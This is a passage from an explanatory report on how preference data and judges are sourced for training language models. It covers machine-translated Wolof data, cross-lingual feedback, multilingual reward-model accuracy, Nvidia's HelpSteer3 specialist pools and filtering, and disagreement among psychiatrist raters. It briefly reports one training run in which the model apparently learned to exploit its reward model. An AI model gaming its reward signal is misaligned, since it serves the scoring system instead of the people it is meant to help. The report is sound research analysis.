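The team started from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and first trained them to imitate about 446,000 example answers. By length, about 77% of this material was machine-translated into Wolof from English or French. Another 9% was paired French and Wolof texts from educational and religious sources, and the rest was English. The paper's data table lists one set of dialogues as "native conversational", but according to its appendix, these were also machine-translated.

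The team then trained the models with direct preference optimization on 233,804 comparisons from a collection made for OLMo 3, another open model. About 98% of these comparisons were in English and none were in Wolof, so no Wolof speaker compared two answers for this training. GPT-4 had scored the answers in some of the comparisons. This step was meant to restore general abilities that the Wolof training might have weakened. For the two largest models, the team then averaged the parameters with those of earlier versions.

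The table shows average scores on Wolof tasks, where 0 is what random output would earn and 1 is the maximum.

| Stage | 4B: understanding, generation | 8B: understanding, generation | 14B: understanding, generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 0.07, −0.02 | 0.07, −0.03 | 0.10, 0.00 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.29, 0.27 |
| After English preferences | 0.30, 0.27 | 0.32, 0.29 | 0.31, 0.28 |
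| After averaging (final) | not used | 0.33, 0.28 | 0.36, 0.31 |

Most of the improvement came from the translated and bilingual examples. The English preferences helped a little, more with understanding than with generation. The largest model did almost as well when the team skipped the preferences and only averaged the parameters. In the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the preferences lowered the generation score from 0.17 to 0.10.

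Twelve Wolof speakers then compared answers from five models without knowing which model wrote which answer. The adapted 8B model had an overall Elo rating of 1051, compared with 742 for the original Qwen3 and 1112 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These ratings give the adapted model an expected score of 86% against the original and 41% against Gemini. It was closer to Gemini in the quality of its Wolof (1058 against 1066) than in correctness (1035 against 1104), though a model this small would probably trail Gemini on facts in any language.

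### Checking the translations and the judge

Two native speakers rated Google Translate's Wolof versions of 50 sentences from 1 to 5, giving averages of 4.59 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof. These are good marks, but the sentences came from FLORES-200, a public translation test set, not from the training data. All were translated from English, while about a third of the translated training text came from French dialogues. Lecorvé and colleagues also had native speakers look at some of the translated instructions, but report no scores for them.

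An automatic measure would have been a poor substitute for these speakers. METEOR, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, correlated at only 0.12 with the speakers' ratings of meaning. Wolof spelling varies, and speakers accept French loanwords such as "pied" for foot, so a good translation can look quite different from the reference. The correlation may also be low because nearly all the sentences got high marks, which leaves little variation to predict. Either way, the comparisons by Wolof speakers are better evidence of improvement than the averages in the table, because the team used METEOR to score most of the translation tasks in its evaluation.

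For free-form Wolof answers, the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Three Wolof speakers reviewed 450 of its scores and accepted 95% of them, and they accepted 99% of the scores from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a lenient test, because someone who would have given an answer 3 out of 5 may well accept a 4 that is already on the screen. If the speakers had scored the answers first, the team could have calculated a kappa. Both Gemini models were also among those evaluated, though the human comparisons ranked them highest too. Lecorvé and colleagues recommend using the judge's scores only to compare models. They did not use this judge to choose training data, so its mistakes could distort the reported results but not the models' training.

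### Synthetic feedback in 23 languages

An experiment at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gave some support to the idea that preferences in one language can improve answers in another. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) produced preference data for 23 languages without human raters. They took about 50,000 English prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and translated them with an open translation model. Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command, which was mainly proficient in English, answered in English, and software translated its answer. Command R+, which was trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the target language. A Cohere reward model then picked the preferred answer.

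The reward model scored the translated answer lower in 91% of pairs. Dang and colleagues hoped that training on these pairs would steer the model being trained away from translated-sounding text. But the translated answers came from the model with weaker multilingual abilities, so the 91% doesn't show that their phrasing lowered their scores.

After online reinforcement learning with English comparisons only, the model beat its original version 46.3% of the time in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3% of the time, with the rest ties. When the same number of comparisons covered five languages, it won 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the other 18. Extending the comparisons to all 23 languages brought no further gain on these open-ended questions. Direct preference optimization, the method Orange later used, transferred much less. With English comparisons only, the model won 42.9% and lost 40.9% in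 other languages, which fits the small effect of English preferences on the Wolof models.

GPT-4 Turbo judged all these wins and losses. It agreed with the reward model on 87.3% of test pairs, but two models can agree because they miss the same errors. An earlier project, Okapi, had translated both prompts and answers, and models with no preference training later outperformed its models. Dang and colleagues suspected that poor translations were the cause.

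In a later refinement of the method, *CroCo* (2026) trained on pairs whose two answers were in different languages, and found that the prompt should be in the same language as the preferred answer. Matching it to the rejected answer lowered performance in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French.

### How errors reach the trained model

Machine translation tends to carry over the word order and idiom of the source language, producing what linguists call translationese. A model that imitates translated answers learns to write that way. Translation can also invalidate a preference. An English answer may have won because it rhymed. Its Hindi translation probably doesn't rhyme, but the record still lists it as the winner.

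*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) has the best available figures on how often English preference labels still hold after translation. The team used Google Translate to put a set of English comparisons into 23 languages, then asked native speakers of three of them to choose the better answer. The speakers agreed with the original English label for 80.0% of the pairs in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the team filtered the data and discussed disagreements with the speakers, and the discussions account for part of that rise. The initial figures make translation look more damaging than it was, because most disagreements were about whether a harmless refusal should beat a helpful but harmful answer.

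A model judge may also miss errors in a language it handles poorly, as GPT-4 did with the Odia answers in PARIKSHA. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that model judges systematically favour machine translations over human-written text, especially in low-resource languages. The judges tended to choose the text to which a language model would assign a higher probability. This need not conflict with the 91% that Cohere found, since both of Cohere's answers came from language models.

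A model judge also makes the same mistake on every similar pair, and, as with human raters, training then amplifies whatever errors the judge misses. This may have happened in one of Cohere's runs. When Dang and colleagues increased the data to 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, performance fell substantially after half a pass through the data. They suggest that the model had learned to exploit the reward model on some languages and prompts.

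### Reward models and judges outside English

Gureja and colleagues used their translated comparisons to test about 25 reward models and model judges. The performance of language models acting as judges fell by 3% on average when they moved from English to the other languages. The drop was more than 8% for models that output only a score and for models trained with direct preference optimization and used as reward models. The largest drop was more than 13%.

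The averages hide large differences between languages. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the correct answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (score only) | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B (score only) | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% |
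| Tülu 2 13B (direct preference optimization) | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% |

A developer who tested the Tülu model only in German would not know that it did little better than chance in Persian. A better translation program raised accuracy by one to three points, so some of the apparent weakness came from the translation of the test material.

These results are from 2024, and *CroCo* reports that a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and a recent Qwen model outperform the original ones. But the benchmark provides little evidence about languages such as Wolof. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges of images and text, reports that none of the benchmark's 23 languages counts as low-resource and adds Kazakh for that reason. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced a separate benchmark for cultural knowledge, which Gureja and colleagues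 had left for later work.

A judge can also do well on the benchmark without showing that it can recognise natural Greek. The same program translated both answers in each pair, so both contain similar translationese, and the judge can choose between them by content alone. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) uses the same data to look for language bias in evaluators and describes all of it as professional human translation, but Gureja and colleagues state that they used Google Translate and had people check the results.

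The bias named in that title, higher scores for languages with fewer resources, would let through more bad answers in Wolof than in English if a developer trained on every answer that scored above 4. It would not affect comparisons between two Wolof answers if it raised both scores equally.

Model judges also agree with people more on some questions than on others. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a study in which GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.42 on whether a text assumed someone's gender, 0.14 on gender mistakes, and 0.03 on quality. Agreement was even weaker in some low-resource languages.

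One workaround is to translate answers into English before judging them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared this with judging the original text and found close agreement for most languages. The results for Zulu differed slightly, and the researchers suggest that translation may have lost some information.

Another approach is to collect a small number of native judgments and train a model judge on them. In Meta's *MENLO* project, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,423 comparisons of how native-like answers were in 47 language varieties, about 137 per variety. Training on these comparisons substantially improved the judges, which could then be used to improve other models, but the judges' verdicts still differed from people's.

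### A fluent model with a disfluent judge

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues at the University of Oslo found in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) that a judge with poor Norwegian can train a model to write good Norwegian answers. They began with a model that had already been trained on a great deal of Norwegian text, and used 1,000 English examples to teach it the format of a conversation. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each translated prompt and the judge scored them. The model never trained on a translated answer. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy to imitate machine-translated answers to the same prompts.

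Five native speakers compared the results for fluency alone, each spending 15 to 20 hours on 300 pairs. The model trained on its own answers won 67.5% of its comparisons with the one trained on translations, counting a tie as half a win. It won 91.8% of its comparisons with Mistral Nemo, which had served as its judge.

The researchers then repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which had matched the native speakers' consensus in 85.5% of clear cases. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 out of 100, but every model trained with them scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and that of the model trained with it was 0.067.

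Reinforcement learning can only amplify what the model already writes, so a model that almost never produces translationese is fairly safe even with a judge that favors it. Suppose that, of two otherwise equal answers, a judge picks the one with foreign phrasing 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, full training would multiply the odds of such phrasing by about 58. The share of answers with foreign phrasing would rise from 20% to 94%, from 1% to 37%, or from 0.01% to only 0.6%, depending on where the model started. The Norwegian judges may also have had little or no preference about phrasing, in which case training would not have changed the share.

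The method depends on conditions that many languages don't meet. All eight judges understood Norwegian well enough to answer at least 86% of reading-comprehension questions correctly, and the judge had access to a human-written English answer to each prompt. Most importantly, the model needs plenty of native text before this training starts. Lecorvé and colleagues could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof. Adding a stage of training on this text to an earlier version of their model lowered its average score over all tasks and languages from 0.35 to 0.30. They therefore relied on translated answers, which Samuel and colleagues avoided because even 1,000 of them measurably reduced fluency. The Wolof speakers still rated the Orange model's language nearly as highly as Gemini's, but this could be because both models write Wolof that sounds foreign.

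### Hausa, Swahili and French

Developers who rely on multilingual datasets often know little about the quality of the data in any one language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) audits 20 datasets on hate speech, self-harm and similar subjects. Most of the material is labelled text or test prompts rather than preference data, but much of it depends on the same substitutes for native raters. The audit divides the datasets into 25 slices, each covering one language in one dataset: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

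Only six of the 25 slices had a figure for agreement between the people who labelled that language. The two Hausa figures were the highest, at 0.66 and 0.75. Swahili had the lowest, 0.13, in a project that had recruited local fact-checkers and documented its work unusually carefully. Onuoha and colleagues think the labels caused the low agreement, because the project applied a graded severity scale designed for comparing countries to Kenyan politics. Among the slices with agreement figures, the language with the fewest resources did not have the lowest agreement.

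The clearest evidence on translation comes from UbuntuGuard, a 2026 collection of safety policies and conversations. It used the same process for Hausa and Swahili. Language models wrote policies and conversations from experts' English questions, software translated them, and one native speaker per language checked 20 pairs. An automatic measure then scored the translations, with 70 as the minimum acceptable score.

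| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The Hausa policies failed the makers' own test but stayed in the release. Hausa conversations passed easily, so the software could evidently translate everyday Hausa but had trouble with formal documents. This is a reason to check each kind of text separately, which the Orange team did not do with its 50 sentences. A low score should at least have led to a larger human check, even though automatic scores can mislead, as METEOR's did for Wolof.

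Twenty pairs are too few to reveal anything but frequent errors. If 5% of the translations were seriously wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no bad ones 36% of the time. A sample of 50 would contain none 8% of the time.

Descriptions of TukaBench, another of the audited datasets, implied that people had written its Hausa prompts in Hausa. In fact, the prompts were machine-translated from English, and native speakers then edited them. This matters for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in a language that nobody has tested properly.

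Documentation is also poor outside safety data. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks in October 2026. Eight reported annotators' demographics, such as origin or education, and 17 disclosed annotators' pay. Counting each language in each dataset separately, 56% of the material was translated from English. These benchmarks evaluate models, so the figures don't directly describe preference data. But developers use benchmarks like these to decide whether a judge works in a language, and for most of them they can't find out whether the annotators were qualified to read that language.

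### When the alternative is no data

Orange's results make a good case for substitution. The original Qwen3 models performed about as well as random output on most Wolof tasks, and Wolof speakers strongly preferred the adapted version. No model trained on perfect Wolof preferences was available, so the realistic alternatives for a customer in Senegal were a model that could barely use Wolof or a commercial one that Orange might be unable to afford or legally use.

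Orange's own staff could not easily have produced such preferences either. At PARIKSHA's pace of five minutes per comparison, 233,804 comparisons would take about 19,500 hours, or around nine months of full-time work for the twelve people who tested the models. It made sense for them to check results instead of trying to match the volume of English data.

That defence works only if speakers do check the results, and the checks could have been better without taking much longer. The two people who rated 50 test sentences could have rated 50 passages from the training data instead, including some translated from French. The three who reviewed the judge's scores could have written down their own scores first, at least for a subset. Wolof speakers could also have made a few hundred comparisons of Wolof answers, about as many as each Norwegian speaker completed in under 20 hours. This would have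 shown whether the English preferences had changed the models' Wolof in ways that Wolof speakers like.

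## Nvidia's specialist pools

A developer with enough money can hire people who can check the answers in widely used languages and in subjects taught at university. Nvidia did this for HelpSteer3-Preference, a public example of specialist routing, in which each prompt goes to raters qualified in its subject or language.

Wang and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 models supplied the answers. The team sorted the prompts into four sets, including one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and each set had its own pool of raters.

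| Set | Comparisons | Requirement for raters | Weighted kappa | Reasons that mention correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No particular expertise | 0.896 | 49.4% |
| STEM | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 | 62.4% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 | 55.1% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 | 41.9% |

The data-labelling company Scale AI recruited the first three pools, and a company called Translated recruited the fourth. Three to five people rated each pair independently, and both companies took steps to enforce Nvidia's ban on AI tools.

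The last column gives the share of raters' written reasons that contained a word such as "accurate" or "wrong". The STEM raters used such words most often, much as Xu and colleagues' specialists mentioned accuracy more often than lay raters did. But answers to science questions also contain more that can be right or wrong, and the multilingual raters wrote much shorter reasons.

Raters outside the Code pool also corrected mistakes in the sorting: they had to skip tasks in other languages, and flag and skip any that required programming. Google had withdrawn a similar option from its Gemini raters. However, Nvidia's guidelines had no flag for a scientific question outside the rater's field. Wang and colleagues don't say whether Scale AI matched biologists to biology questions or sent them any STEM prompt.

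Qualified raters do not always read carefully either. The dataset's public page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, shows an example from the Code set. The user wanted a program that reverses the order of the words in a text, reverses the letters in each word, inserts each word's first letter between its other letters, and enforces a 20-word limit. One rater complained that the first answer's program did none of these things, though it does all four. Another rater called it fully correct. A third objected that it inserted the wrong letter, but whether it did depends on how one reads an ambiguous instruction.

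### What the filter removes

Wang and colleagues attribute their high kappas to filtering, strict recruitment and quality control. But the filtering alone could explain much of the result.

Raters scored each pair −3, −2 or −1 if they preferred the first answer, and +1, +2 or +3 if they preferred the second. They could also reject both answers, and if even one rater did so, the team removed the pair from the dataset. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three scores closest together and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

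With five raters, this last rule can never discard a pair, because at least three of the five must prefer the same answer, and three scores on the same side of zero differ by at most two points. Suppose the scores are +1, +1, +2, −3 and −3, because two raters noticed that the second answer contains a serious error. The filter keeps +1, +1 and +2, and the dataset records a slight preference for the wrong answer with almost perfect agreement. If only three people had rated the pair and given +1, +2 and −3, the filter would have discarded it.

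Filtering can produce a high kappa even if the raters know nothing. If three people score every pair at random, their kappa is zero before filtering. Of the 216 equally likely combinations of scores, 60 pass the filter. Among those 60, the weighted kappa is 0.83 if −1 and +1 count as two points apart, or 0.76 if they count as neighbouring categories. Leaving out ties raises these figures to 0.86 and 0.77.

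Nvidia's raters were certainly not choosing at random, because the team would have lost 72% of its pairs if three people had scored them randomly. The best guide to their real agreement is the previous dataset, which had a similar filter and also used raters from Scale AI. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported a kappa of 0.489 before filtering. Keeping the closest three scores and dropping the 10% of tasks with large disagreements raised it to 0.843, and leaving out ties raised it to 0.878. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report neither the unfiltered kappa nor the share of pairs they dropped. Outsiders can't calculate the unfiltered kappa, because Nvidia released at most three individual scores per pair.

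*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports even lower unfiltered figures, with weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref, another preference dataset, and 0.389 for preferences inferred from the separate scores in HelpSteer2.

The multilingual set may have a lower kappa because its raters gave more scores near zero, not because they disagreed more. Kappa falls when scores vary less overall, even if the gaps between raters stay the same. A rough calculation from the reported spreads gives about the same typical gap between two retained scores in the multilingual and general sets.

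Filtering can also mislead people who use the data later. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences from two raters who agree predict a third rater's choice. The third rater agreed 96% of the time when the two preferences were weak and 100% of the time when they were stronger. The paper treats this as support for using preference strength in training. But if the two scores average more than 1.5 in the same direction, the two-point limit would have filtered out any example with a third score on the other side, so 100% was the only possible result.

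Filtering is reasonable because the odd score out often comes from someone careless, such as the rater who overlooked most of the JavaScript program. A majority of qualified raters is usually right, and discarding a doubtful pair is better than training on a wrong label. But the filter uses only the scores, so it treats a rater who found an error the same way as a careless one. To help separate them, a reviewer could read the written reasons whenever someone gives a 3 against the majority, and check any specific error mentioned.

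### Languages and subjects outside the pools

The multilingual set covers 13 languages: Chinese, Korean, French, Spanish, Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese, Italian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian. Chinese makes up 30% of it. Hindi, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili are missing, even though each has many millions of speakers. The selection followed the languages in a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it reflects who used ChatGPT before April 2023 and chose to share their conversations.

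Raters who are fluent in these languages may not know the subject of a question. The multilingual raters had to skip programming tasks, but they were not required to skip a chemistry question in Korean. Someone fluent in Korean could judge the phrasing of the answer and miss an error in the chemistry, as PARIKSHA's raters might have done with health and finance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on combinations such as programming questions in other languages.

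Raters in all the pools also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This avoids training a model on doubtful advice, but it leaves out the subjects where a fluent wrong answer may harm users most. A developer who wants specialist preferences about drug interactions would have to collect them separately.

### Did the specialists improve the reward models?

Wang and colleagues report reward-model scores of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The best previous reward models had scored 70.1% and 64.3%. The two new scores come from different models, and training on all the data produced lower scores on both benchmarks.

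| Training data | Comparisons in the set | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and Code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of specialists. The sets differ in prompts and size as well as raters, and the multilingual raters came from a different supplier. The model trained on the STEM set scored slightly higher on RM-Bench than the one trained on the general set, with about a quarter of the data, which is encouraging, but slightly lower on JudgeBench. To measure what specialists add, the team could have had the general pool rate the 4,918 STEM pairs as well, trained a second model on those ratings, and compared the two models.

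Instructions to raters may matter as much as their qualifications. The Code set's raters had all worked in software, but the model trained only on their choices got 54.8% of JudgeBench's programming questions right, compared with 66.7% for the STEM model. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because they had told the Code raters to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark tests only whether the program works.

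The multilingual set's success on RM-Bench has more to do with answer length than with language. RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers. When both answers were concise, the multilingual model and the model trained on the three English sets both chose the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the multilingual model chose correctly 78.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the English model.

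The difference probably comes from the raters' choices. Preferred answers were on average 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual set, 8.7% longer in the general set, 10.6% in STEM and 19.4% in Code, although raters had instructions to favour the shorter of two equally good answers. Hiring specialists therefore won't by itself stop a reward model from learning to favour length. The specialists weren't necessarily biased, since the longer answers may often have been better.

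The team then used the reward models to train a chatbot. On one test, training with the English reward model lengthened the chatbot's answers from about 1,800 characters to 6,900, while training with the multilingual one hardly changed their length. GPT-4 Turbo scored the long answers higher (9.24 out of 10, up from 8.29), but model judges may also be biased towards length.

In one example, a user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The chatbot trained with the English reward model added a guide to the notation that contained errors. It said A2 was a quarter note and A4 a whole note, but if A2 is a quarter note, A4 is a half note. It also said an apostrophe changes the pitch by a semitone, when it raises the note by an octave. Wang and colleagues suggest that such elaborate answers are most useful to beginners, and that beginners may have made up much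 of the general pool because nobody screened it for expertise. Beginners are also the least likely to notice errors in the guide.

Newer reward models have overtaken Nvidia's. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a Skywork-Reward-V2 model at 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. The Skywork model has 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Nvidia's, and its developers combined human and machine labelling. One version of Skill-RM itself reached 91.5% on RM-Bench, and another reached 85.2% on JudgeBench.

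High scores on these benchmarks evidently don't require a large pool of specialists, but the benchmarks mostly test answers that are easy to check. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), 757 of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts are programming or mathematics problems that a computer can check, and 441 test whether a model should refuse a request. Only 129 involve spotting a factual error in an ordinary answer.

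### Routing step by step

To route prompts, a developer first has to classify them by language and subject. A language model can do much of this, because recognising a question as cardiology is far easier than answering it. Some prompts, such as a chemistry question in Korean, need two labels.

Software then matches each prompt to a pool. Raters in narrow pools have more relevant knowledge, but there are fewer of them, so prompts wait longer. If nobody available knows both Korean and chemistry, the developer can split the rating. A Korean speaker can judge the language while a chemist checks a translation for factual errors, provided the form has separate fields for the two ratings.

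Somebody also has to verify the raters' credentials. A certificate shows that a person studied chemistry, but not that the same person is using the account or remembers the material. Test questions with known errors are a more direct check, especially if raters keep receiving them after hiring. Nvidia left recruitment to its suppliers, and Wang and colleagues do not describe how Scale AI verified degrees and work experience, or how many applicants had misstated them.

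A specialist pool can still choose mostly correct answers if some raters have false credentials. In the earlier example, qualified raters chose the correct answer 90% of the time and unqualified ones 30%. If a fifth of the pool is unqualified, a single rater is right 78% of the time and a majority of three 88% of the time. The wrong answer would usually win the vote only if more than two thirds of the pool were unqualified. The risk is greater where few real specialists apply, as with the Amharic speakers on Mechanical Turk.

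The developer also needs a rule for prompts that fit no pool. It can hold them until it recruits a suitable rater through a professional body or a language community, or it can collect ratings of tone and layout only and leave correctness blank. Sending these prompts to the general pool without marking them is the worst choice, because the resulting labels look the same as reliable ones.

### What routing costs

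Wang and colleagues do not report what they paid, so this example uses assumed figures. A developer has 10,000 prompts, of which 2,000 need a specialist. Generalists earn $16 an hour, the starting wage at GlobalLogic, and take five minutes per comparison. Specialists earn $65 an hour, the top of a range for xAI's raters in a headline linked from Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. They take 15 minutes per comparison, the low end of what Xu and colleagues' specialists reported.

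A comparison then costs $1.33 from a generalist and $16.25 from a specialist. On the specialised prompts, 5% of generalists and all specialists are qualified, with the same accuracy as before. These costs exclude recruitment, suppliers' fees and prompt classification.

| Plan | Cost | Specialised prompts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Three generalists for every prompt | $40,000 | 25% |
| Three specialists for every prompt | $487,500 | 97% |
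| Three specialists for specialised prompts, three generalists for the rest | $129,500 | 97% |
| One specialist for specialised prompts, three generalists for the rest | $64,500 | 90% |

Routing saves about $358,000 compared with hiring specialists for everything. Using one specialist per specialised prompt adds $24,500 to the cheapest plan and corrects about 1,290 labels, at $19 each. Adding a second and third specialist costs another $65,000 and corrects only 144 more, at about $450 each. On these assumptions, a developer should usually spend that money on more prompts instead.

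The conclusion depends on specialists being right 90% of the time. On the difficult medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, a single clinician was right 57.7% of the time. If each specialist were right 60% of the time, a majority of three would be right 65% of the time, so the extra votes would still add little.

Misclassifying prompts can reduce accuracy more than using too few specialists. If the software mistakes a fifth of the specialised prompts for general ones, accuracy in the one-specialist plan falls from 90% to 77%. Sending doubtful cases to a specialist would therefore make sense.

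Quality control adds to all these costs. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier Nvidia dataset, reports that each annotation went through at least two human reviews and that the supplier and researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Discarding half would double every cost in the table, not counting the reviewers' pay.

### Hiring specialists in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot, Grok. Business Insider broke the news, and other outlets carried it, including Reuters in *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). According to Entrepreneur, the company told workers that it no longer needed most of its generalists. The laid-off workers lost access to its systems immediately, but xAI said it would pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30. It also said it would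 immediately expand its specialist team tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance.

xAI was still recruiting specialists the following spring. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes job postings for bankers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about subjects such as distressed investing. Then, in June, the company paused hiring for specialists, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). It had by then sought accountants, scientists and even comedians. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team still included hundreds of experts.

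The move towards specialists has therefore been uneven. News of the job losses among Google's super raters broke the same month xAI cut its generalists.

Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep hiring specialists, and take this as a sign that specialists' work remains valuable even to companies with the best models. The hiring is reasonable evidence that the companies expect a benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is or whether it comes from preference data. Specialists may also write example answers and explain how to solve problems, and xAI's finance experts were to teach Grok to reason through financial models.

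In slides about the dataset, Wang and colleagues describe expert annotators as "hard to recruit". Most of xAI's rivals rely heavily on contractors from other firms, according to Bloomberg. This gives them access to more people, but they usually depend on those firms' word about who is qualified.

### Whether to keep paying unqualified raters

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) makes a stronger argument for specialists. He writes that automatic metrics and reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality human annotations can improve them further. If so, software could often judge correctness more accurately than the unqualified raters developers pay to do it.

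Gehrmann bases this on earlier research. His own experiments compare automatic systems with each other, not with people. One tested how well a small translation metric from 2022 and GPT-4o could choose the better of two translations that were close in quality. The metric did better on translations from English into Chinese (86% against 80%) and German (68% against 61%), but considerably worse on translations into English.

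Some of the evidence on unqualified raters supports Gehrmann. Even in 2023, GPT-4 penalised major errors much more heavily than Wu and Aji's crowdworkers did. But in PARIKSHA, GPT-4 praised Odia answers that every native speaker would have rejected, and those speakers had no specialist training. Gehrmann's claim probably holds for hurried crowdworkers checking facts in English, but not for fluent speakers judging a language that models handle badly.

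The claim also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Software can predict whether a reader will find an explanation clear or a joke funny, but it has to learn this from readers. Even for checking facts, human ratings can help build the software. In Gehrmann's second experiment, which tested whether summaries were faithful to news articles, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than an older model trained on people's ratings of similar summaries.

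## When qualified experts disagree

Specialists can disagree about which answer is better, so sending each prompt to them may not settle the question. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score the same chatbot replies with the same rubric and found poor agreement on every quality scored.

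### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

The replies came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each reply answered an invented message from someone with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or heavy drinking. The psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, and then each scored all 360 replies on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each one.

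The table shows the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the replies. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. The other columns give each psychiatrist's average score.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 is safest) | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
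| Severity of harm (5 is safest) | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed considerably on every subject, but they disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. On average, a score differed from the mean of the three scores by 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD.

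In interviews afterwards, the three described different priorities. A put safety first and was fairly content with any reply that did no direct harm. B asked whether a reply would lead the person to seek help. C stressed cultural context and wanted chatbots to state their limits explicitly. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent but incompatible professional philosophies, and that neither further training nor averaging would resolve it.

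### Philosophy, rubric or panel size

The boundaries scores are the main evidence for this conclusion, but a badly written rubric could explain much of the disagreement about them. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

Each level of that scale combines two criteria. A 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. Many replies presumably recommended professional care without mentioning that they came from an AI, so they matched part of each description. C told the interviewer that only an explicit reminder earned a high score, while A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

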